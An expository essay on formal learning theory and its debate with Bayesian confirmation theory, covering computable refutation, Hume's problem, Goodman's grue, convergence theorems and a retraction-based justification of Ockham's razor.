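No computer can both follow that rule and be guaranteed to reach the truth about this theory. Suppose some computable method always rejects the theory as soon as the data contradict it, and settles on accepting it if it is true. On the true stream, the method then always accepts after some observation, say the thousandth. Some finite table contains the first thousand correct entries, and the proof requires only that this table exist, not that anyone know its contents. A programmer with the table could find out whether program 1,001 halts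 by adding a 0 to the table and running the method on the result. If the method accepts, the program never halts. If the method rejects, the program does halt, and running it reveals the step. The programmer adds the correct entry and goes on to program 1,002. With the table built in, this procedure would determine which programs halt, which Turing proved impossible.

The example needs the step numbers because, if the stream gave only "halts" or "never halts" and wrongly gave "halts" for some program, no finite run of that program would expose the error. Kelly and Schulte proved more generally that if each observation can take only finitely many values, and a computer can refute a theory that predicts every observation, then a computer can also work out the predictions.

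Their own theory is more extreme than the halting example. No formula of arithmetic defines its predictions, but a computer can still refute it because each observation includes a number that helps the computer check the rest. Even an inquirer who could look up which programs halt could not both follow the rule and be sure of the truth about the theory.

The result matters to Bayesians because they must give probability zero to any hypothesis that the data contradict. They can reply that their rules describe an ideal reasoner with no computational limits, and such a reasoner could follow this rule and still find the truth. But it doesn't follow that a computer, or a person with a computer's limits, should imitate the ideal reasoner.

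Kelly later compared computation to induction in *Uncomputability*. Someone watching a program run is in much the same position as the ornithologist. If the program halts, the watcher will eventually see it halt, but if it never halts, no finite wait will prove that. The watcher can guess "never halts" and change the answer if the program stops, as the bold method does with ravens.

### Inferring the parts of the mind

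Glymour applied the approach to a working science in "On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology" (1994). Many neuropsychologists think of the mind as a set of fairly independent modules that pass information to one another. One module might analyse the sounds of a spoken word and send the result to another that recognises the word. Researchers try to discover the modules and their connections by comparing the abilities of healthy people with those of people with brain damage.

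Glymour asked whether any method was guaranteed to settle on the true theory of these connections, given complete evidence about normal and abnormal abilities. He argued that none was, because some different architectures produce exactly the same evidence about stimuli and responses. For example, if repeating a word requires two modules in a row, and neither has any other job, then damage to either or both removes the ability to repeat words. Damage to a single module that did the whole task would have the same effect. Researchers could not distinguish the two architectures by studying more patients unless they also had another kind of evidence.

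Jeffrey Bub replied in the same year that further assumptions would remove the difficulty. If the modules are connected only in certain restricted ways, a complete set of behavioural observations determines the structure of a normal mind, and there is a reliable method for finding it. The two results are compatible, and they show neuropsychologists which assumptions their inferences depend on. Behavioural evidence alone cannot settle whether real minds satisfy Bub's assumptions, because inferences from that evidence depend on them.

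Glymour also examined richer evidence, including double dissociations, in which one patient understands spoken words but not written ones and another understands written words but not spoken ones. The first case alone might suggest that reading uses all the modules used to understand speech, plus others. The second case rules that out, because damage to the speech modules would then have impaired reading too.

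### Is inquiry too varied for one theory?

The neuropsychology case follows a real science unusually closely for the early literature. In his review of Kevin Kelly's *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry*, Patrick Suppes (1998) complained that the book analysed no scientific example in detail and was enormously far from practice, though he added that Kelly openly admitted this. Suppes also doubted that there was any scientific reason to demand success in every possible world, when statisticians are content with success with probability one.

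Larvor, who welcomes formal learning theory, gives a more general reason for the distance. He thinks enquiries are too diverse for there to be a science of enquiry. Much of what philosophers have learned about method concerns features that differ from one science to another. For example, a good theory should explain the phenomena in its field, but scientists sometimes redraw the field's boundaries. Galileo separated the study of motion from Aristotle's general study of change, and joined the physics of the earth to that of the heavens. Larvor doubts that any formal theory could show where such boundaries belong, because what unites primatology is quite different from what unites physics.

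Larvor also objects that the theory's inquirers are passive. They receive a stream of facts that are beyond doubt, whereas real scientists must decide what to look for and need skill to turn an experiment into evidence. Scientists' beliefs also affect what they find. A doctor who believes disease comes from an imbalance of humours has no reason to look for germs, and may never receive the data that would refute this belief. Learning theorists have studied inquirers who choose their next observation, but Larvor finds nothing in the theory to represent a scientist who misses data because of a false belief.

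According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, learning theorists' recommendations depend on the question, the background knowledge, the means of observation and the inquirer's aims, and they do not claim to have found a universal method. This answers the charge that they ignore variety, but someone still has to specify those four things before the theorems apply, and Larvor's examples suggest that this is often the hardest part.

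The objection about passive inquirers applies more to the positive results than to the negative ones. Larvor accepts that a proof of impossibility can reasonably assume that all the facts eventually arrive, since a learner who fails with complete data will also fail with less. But a guarantee of success depends on the data arriving, and for the doctor they might not.

### Steel and Howson on Hume

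David Hume raised a more basic problem in the *Treatise* of 1739, when he asked what justifies beliefs about things nobody has observed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* presents his argument as a dilemma. Demonstrative reasoning cannot supply the justification, because we can always conceive of the future differing from the past. Probable reasoning cannot either, because it already assumes that the future will resemble the past.

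Daniel Steel argued in 2010 that learning theory answers Hume's problem of induction. He treated the principle of induction as a rule to follow, not as a claim that nature is uniform. In simple cases, such as asking whether all ravens are black, he argued that a method is guaranteed to reach the truth if and only if it follows the rule. The proof is mathematical and does not rely on the assumption that the future will resemble the past, so Steel held that it avoids the circularity Hume found in attempts to justify induction.

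Colin Howson, a Bayesian, replied in a 2011 paper, "No Answer to Hume", that Steel's defence of induction was fallacious and that learning theory could not, even in principle, answer Hume's question.

The dispute depends largely on which of Hume's questions is at issue. If Hume is asking why anyone should generalise at all, Steel has a good answer, because someone who never generalises will never reach the truth if all ravens are black. But Hume also asked why we should expect the next case to resemble earlier ones, and on that question Howson seems to be right. After a hundred black ravens, the theorem gives no reason to think that the next will be black. It guarantees only that the method will recover if the next one is white.

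### Random samples

Most of these results assume that data can contradict a hypothesis outright, but data can't contradict a statistical hypothesis in this way. If a coin has a 90 per cent chance of landing heads, a thousand tails in a row are extremely improbable but still possible, so no finite run of tosses can refute the hypothesis with certainty.

Konstantin Genin (2018) and Hanti Lin (2025) have extended the approach to random samples. Genin replaces certainty with a limit on the chance of error. A hypothesis is statistically verifiable if, for any chance of error the inquirer chooses, such as 1 in 100, there is a method whose chance of declaring the hypothesis true never exceeds that level at any sample size if the hypothesis is false, and approaches 1 as the sample grows if it is true.

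"The coin is biased" is verifiable in this sense, because a large enough sample will probably reveal any bias. "The coin is exactly fair" is not verifiable, because for any sample size there is a bias too slight for a sample of that size to detect. But it is statistically refutable, so it has the same place in the new ranking as "all ravens are black" in the old one.

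## 2004: the case against probability as the logic of justification

Kelly and Glymour made their most direct case against the Bayesians in a chapter of Hitchcock's (2004) *Contemporary Debates in Philosophy of Science*, a book of paired essays that give opposite answers to the same question. One question was whether probability captures the logic of scientific confirmation or justification. Patrick Maher, a philosopher at the University of Illinois, argued that it captures the logic of confirmation, while Kelly and Glymour argued that it does not capture the logic of justification. These positions are not exact opposites, and part of the dispute is whether confirmation and justification are the same thing.

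### The argument

Kelly and Glymour accepted that the Bayesian definition of confirmation as a rise in probability fits many of scientists' judgments. For example, Bayes' rule implies that a successful prediction counts for more if it was surprising. But they objected that a change in probability is the wrong kind of thing to be a justification.

Science has many aims, but Kelly and Glymour start from the one they consider most characteristic, finding true answers to questions about nature. They use "truth" loosely here. Someone who wants only a theory that fits all future observations faces the same difficulty, which is that the goal goes beyond any finite evidence.

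The second premise is that a means is justified insofar as it achieves its end efficiently. The justification of a scientific conclusion should therefore reflect how hard it is to find the true answer to the question and how efficiently the scientist's method finds it. One measure of efficiency is the number of *retractions*, or withdrawals of an earlier answer, that a method makes before it converges.

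The third premise is that a degree of confirmation measures neither of these things. Suppose a light is always either green or blue, and a Bayesian wants to know whether it will change colour never, once, or at least twice. After a long run of green, the probability of "never" might reach 0.99. Then the light turns blue, and the probability falls to 0. After a long run of blue, the probability of "once" might reach 0.99, until the light turns green again. The Bayesian was equally confident both times, although two reversals lay ahead the first time and only one the second. The Bayesian also couldn't tell from the 0.99 whether another method would have needed fewer reversals.

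Kelly and Glymour concluded that Bayesian updating is one method among many, justified on a given question only if it answers that question efficiently. John Norton's survey *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory* lists this view among the global challenges because the view treats inductive support as secondary to whatever methods reliably reach the truth.

A Bayesian is most likely to reject the second premise. A doctor who asks whether the evidence justifies a diagnosis wants to know how much to believe it now, and a count of possible future retractions does not measure that. Kelly and Glymour would answer that nothing can provide the security the doctor wants. But the doctor still has to decide whether to operate, and a probability is more useful for that decision than a guarantee about the long run.

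### When no method could do better

No method can establish with certainty that the light will stay green forever, or that all ravens are black. Sceptics infer that induction is unjustified. Kelly and Glymour argue instead that the bold method, which here says "always green" until the light changes, is justified because it is reliable and no method can offer a stronger guarantee. Kelly says that procedures are commonly justified this way in theoretical computer science.

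Logicians already reason this way about proofs. No program can determine whether any given formula of standard predicate logic is contradictory. Logicians therefore accept a program that eventually identifies every contradictory formula but may run forever on a consistent one. They do not consider the program unjustified for lacking an ability that no program could have.

The best possible method may still be a poor one. Kelly and Glymour's example is whether matter is infinitely divisible, when the only evidence is whether physicists have managed to cut it further. This question is as hard as whether all but finitely many ravens are black. The best method will settle on the truth if matter is only finitely divisible, but otherwise it may keep changing its answer forever. On their view this method is justified too. That is far from the ordinary use of the word, since few people would say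 that the method's latest answer deserved belief.

### Ten black ravens

A calculation about ravens illustrates why following Bayes' rule does not by itself lead to the truth. Suppose that an ornithologist has no idea what proportion of ravens are black and treats every proportion from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This is a uniform prior. If the proportion is *p*, the probability that the first ten ravens are all black is *p*¹⁰, and the average of *p*¹⁰ over all proportions is 1/11. For eleven black ravens the average is 1/12. After ten black ravens, the probability that the next is black is therefore

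(1/12) / (1/11) = 11/12.

But the probability that all ravens in an endless sequence are black is 0. Before any observations, the probability that the first *n* are all black is 1/(*n* + 1), which approaches 0 as *n* grows. Observing ten black ravens makes this probability 11 times as high, but it still approaches 0 as *n* grows. The same is true after observing a million black ravens.

A second ornithologist gives "all ravens are black" a prior probability of one half and spreads the other half evenly over the proportions. Ten black ravens have probability 1 if the hypothesis is true and 1/11 otherwise, so the probability of the hypothesis after seeing them is

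(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/11) = 11/12.

After *n* black ravens, the second ornithologist's probability that all ravens are black is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which approaches 1. One nonblack raven reduces it to 0. The second ornithologist therefore converges to the truth in every world, whereas the first gives that hypothesis probability 0 forever, even if it is true. Both update by the same rule, so the difference is entirely due to their priors.

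### Maher's defence of probability

Maher wanted to explicate confirmation, which means replacing the vague everyday concept with a precise one that is similar, simple and theoretically fruitful. He defined a probability function meant to represent the degree of belief that evidence justifies. Evidence then confirms a hypothesis if it raises the justified degree of belief in that hypothesis, given what is already known. He proved that this definition agrees with many ordinary judgments. For example, a hypothesis usually gains support when one of its consequences turns out to be true, and gains more when a second one does.

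Maher's function contains a parameter for how fast one learns from experience. The value he favoured amounts to a uniform prior when a property and its absence are equally likely at the start. He proved that his function gives probability 0 to simple generalisations about infinitely many things, and acknowledged that this differs from the ordinary concept of confirmation. He solved this by considering only finite populations. Among 1,000 ravens, the uniform prior gives "all are black" a probability of 1/1,001, and ten black ravens raise this to 11/1,001, so the evidence confirms the generalisation but leaves it very improbable.

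Maher also used his definition to correct some common intuitions. For example, he showed that a black raven can disconfirm "all ravens are black", though many philosophers have thought it must confirm it. In his example, there are only two things, each with a probability of 0.001 of being a raven. The generalisation starts with a probability of 0.9985, mostly because there are probably no ravens to contradict it. Learning that one of the things is a black raven lowers this to 0.8995, because the other is now much more likely to be a raven and might not be black. Learning instead that one of them is neither black nor a raven raises the probability to 0.9994.

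For the raven paradox, Kelly and Glymour asked which data an inquirer could do without. Removing all the white shoes from the data stream would not delay the inquirer in finding the truth or require more retractions, but removing the ravens would prevent any method from finding it. This explains, without using any prior, why ornithologists do not study shoes. Maher's numbers depend on his choice of starting probabilities, but they show how much a particular observation should change someone's opinion, a question that Kelly and Glymour leave open.

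The Bayesian programme has continued since 2004. Eagle (2023) argues that the probability of a hypothesis given all the evidence represents its overall support, and that this idea can be used to reconstruct many accepted rules of scientific method.

### Theorems that Bayesians will converge

Savage's theorem is one of several results about Bayesians reaching the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* presents another. A more general theorem, standard in probability theory, applies to any hypothesis about the data stream that has a definite probability. It shows that a Bayesian must be certain (assign probability 1) that the hypothesis's probability will approach 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

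The first ornithologist never learns the truth if all ravens are black, but still satisfies this theorem because they gave that possibility probability 0 from the start. In 1994 Cory Juhl and Kelly objected that the theorem leaves out every failure to which the Bayesian's own prior assigns probability 0.

The objection is more serious for questions that no method can settle, such as whether all but finitely many ravens are black. A demon can defeat any Bayesian by showing black ravens until the probability of the hypothesis rises above one half, then white ones until it falls below, and so on. Every Bayesian therefore fails on some data stream and, by the theorem, is certain that no such stream will occur.

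Gordon Belot argued in 2013 that this makes Bayesians arrogant. He considered Bayesians so open-minded that further data could always persuade them either that such a hypothesis is probably true or that it is probably false. For them, failure is typical in a topological sense. If two people take turns adding finite runs of observations to the stream, one of them can make the Bayesian fail no matter what the other does. Yet the Bayesian must assign probability 0 to failing.

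Adam Elga replied that the theorem depends on countable additivity, an assumption that Bayesians can reject. It requires the probabilities of an endless list of incompatible possibilities to add up to the probability that one of them is true. Suppose someone gives "all ravens are black" a probability of one half and is otherwise sure that a nonblack raven will appear, but gives probability 0 to its first appearing at any particular position in the sequence. This person is then certain in advance of any finite run of black ravens, so observing one doesn't change the probabilities. If all ravens are black, the probability stays at one half forever, an outcome to which this person gave a probability of one half.

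Elga's reply shows that Bayesians need not be arrogant, but it does not preserve the guarantee of convergence. The person in the illustration may never answer a question that the bold method from the opening example always eventually answers correctly.

Simon Huttegger, who kept closer to the usual theory, argued in 2015 that Belot's worry largely disappears if one considers what Bayesians can learn from a very large but finite number of observations. This is a good defence of Bayesian methods in ordinary science, where nobody collects infinite data. It does not help with the ravens, because no finite number of observations can settle whether the exceptions will eventually stop.

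### Salmon's complaint and Goodman's riddle

Learning theory also had a gap because, as Salmon had complained, a method can conjecture anything today and still converge in the limit. In *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, Kelly (2005) recalls that he and Oliver Schulte began to study retractions to answer this complaint. Putnam had counted these changes of mind in 1965, and computer scientists had since used such counts to classify problems, but Kelly and Schulte used them to choose between methods. If a method should converge with as few retractions as possible, its current conjecture matters.

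Nelson Goodman's riddle of induction is an example. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain time, or if it is blue and not examined before then. All the emeralds examined before that time are both green and grue, but any grue emerald first examined later would be blue. The riddle is why we should predict that later emeralds will be green rather than grue.

Suppose an inquirer already knows that either all the emeralds in the data stream are green, or they are green up to some time and blue from then on. Each possible time of change gives a different version of "grue." An inquirer who projects "green" conjectures that all emeralds are green and, if a blue one appears, switches to the version of "grue" with the right time. This takes at most one retraction. An inquirer who projects some version of "grue" while its critical time is still ahead may need two. If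 only green emeralds appear, this inquirer must eventually switch to "all green" to converge, and a blue emerald could appear just afterwards, forcing a second retraction.

Goodman pointed out that one can redescribe the evidence using "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", so that green emeralds seem to be the ones that change. This does not change the number of retractions, because the possible worlds and the conjectures stay the same. But a different set of possible worlds could give "grue" the advantage. The argument therefore shows only that projecting "green" is more efficient for this question with this background knowledge, not that "green" is a better concept in itself.

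Kelly and Glymour accept that the right conjecture depends on the question. If someone asks how often emeralds change from grue to bleen or back, the efficient first answer is "never", which implies that later emeralds will be blue. They argue that people's interests determine which questions they ask, but not which methods answer those questions efficiently. This is consistent, but two people with the same evidence could make opposite predictions because they asked different questions. Maher's solution has a similar limit, since his function favours "green" only if the basic predicates of the language express ordinary concepts.

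### Why prefer simple theories?

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, a policy known as Ockham's razor. But the truth may be complex, so it is hard to say why this policy should help them find it. In 1980 Glymour proposed that the same data test a unified theory in more ways than a disunified one. By 2004 he no longer thought this was enough to justify the razor, because passing severe tests makes a theory more impressive but does not explain why the world should be simple.

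Bayesians can explain the preference for simple theories by giving them higher prior probabilities, but this assumes what it is supposed to explain. In a subtler version, which Kelly also rejects, a simple theory and a complex one each start with a probability of one half. The simple theory can be true in only one way, while the complex one can be true in, say, 100 equally likely ways. If the data fit the simple theory and just one version of the complex theory, the simple theory becomes 100 times as probable as the complex one. But it was already 100 times as probable as that version before the data came in. If all 101 possibilities had started out equally probable, the two that fit the data would still be equally probable.

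Kelly's alternative counts retractions, or changes of mind. In one example, a machine emits a finite number of particles at unpredictable times, and a scientist has to find out how many. After the scientist has seen two, Ockham's razor recommends the answer "two", because it posits no particles beyond those observed. A colleague ignores the razor and says "three" to save time. If no third particle appears, the colleague must eventually switch to "two" to converge on the right answer. A third particle could then appear, forcing the colleague back to "three". After that, a demon who controls when particles appear can force each of them to change their mind once for every new particle, but the colleague has made one more retraction than the scientist.

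Kelly compares Ockham's razor to a local resident who gives every lost driver the same directions to the motorway. The resident doesn't know where any of the drivers live, and the motorway may lead away from home at first. They are still the best directions, because drivers who ignore them will have to turn around.

To apply this argument more widely, Kelly and Glymour needed a definition of simplicity that did not depend on taste or on the language of a theory, so they based it on the structure of the question. Suppose a light will change colour at most three times, and we want to know how many times it will. If it changes three times, the data will eventually settle the question, so worlds with three changes have the lowest degree of simplicity, 0. If we set those worlds aside, the data will eventually settle the question in any world with two changes, so these have degree 1. Worlds with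 one change have degree 2, and worlds with none have degree 3. An answer is as simple as the simplest world in which it is true.

Kelly proved that if a method ever gives an answer other than the uniquely simplest one compatible with the data, it either fails to converge in some world or risks more retractions than necessary from that moment on. Kelly counts retractions from that moment because a scientist who avoided one by missing a particle should not be free to make an unnecessary one later.

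The chapter also applies the idea to random data, where a retraction occurs when a method's chance of giving some answer falls from high to low. Suppose a scientist measures two quantities and wants to know which have an average of exactly zero. If both do, any method that converges will probably give that answer once the sample is large enough. But one average could differ from zero by too little to detect in a sample of that size. The method would then have to change its answer later, and again if the other average differed by even less. A method that starts with "both are zero" can avoid retracting more than twice, but one that starts with any other answer may need a third retraction. Kelly and Glymour argued on similar grounds that scientists should start with straight lines when fitting curves, and should assume no causal connection between two variables until the data reveal one.

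The argument depends on retractions being worth avoiding. Kelly notes that scientists dislike withdrawing published results, and that even the familiar idea of verification is a guarantee of reaching the truth with at most one change of mind. But scientists might care more about how soon they reach the truth, or about the average number of retractions, than about the largest number a demon could force. Calculating an average requires probabilities, which would bring back the priors Kelly wanted to avoid.

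Simon Fitzpatrick objected in 2013 that Kelly's argument gives no reason to be confident in what simple theories predict. Engineers rely on physical theories when they build bridges, and need to know whether the theories' predictions are likely to be right. If scientists choose even the best-tested theories partly for their simplicity, as Kelly believes, his argument does not justify using them in practice.

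Kelly and Glymour had already conceded the premise of this objection, writing that choosing the simplest theory provides no security against "multiple, horrible surprises in the future". The scientist who says "two" is taking the most efficient route to the truth, but that efficiency is no reason to bet that a third particle will not appear. A Bayesian can offer odds on the third particle, but the odds will depend on how probable the Bayesian initially thought further particles were.
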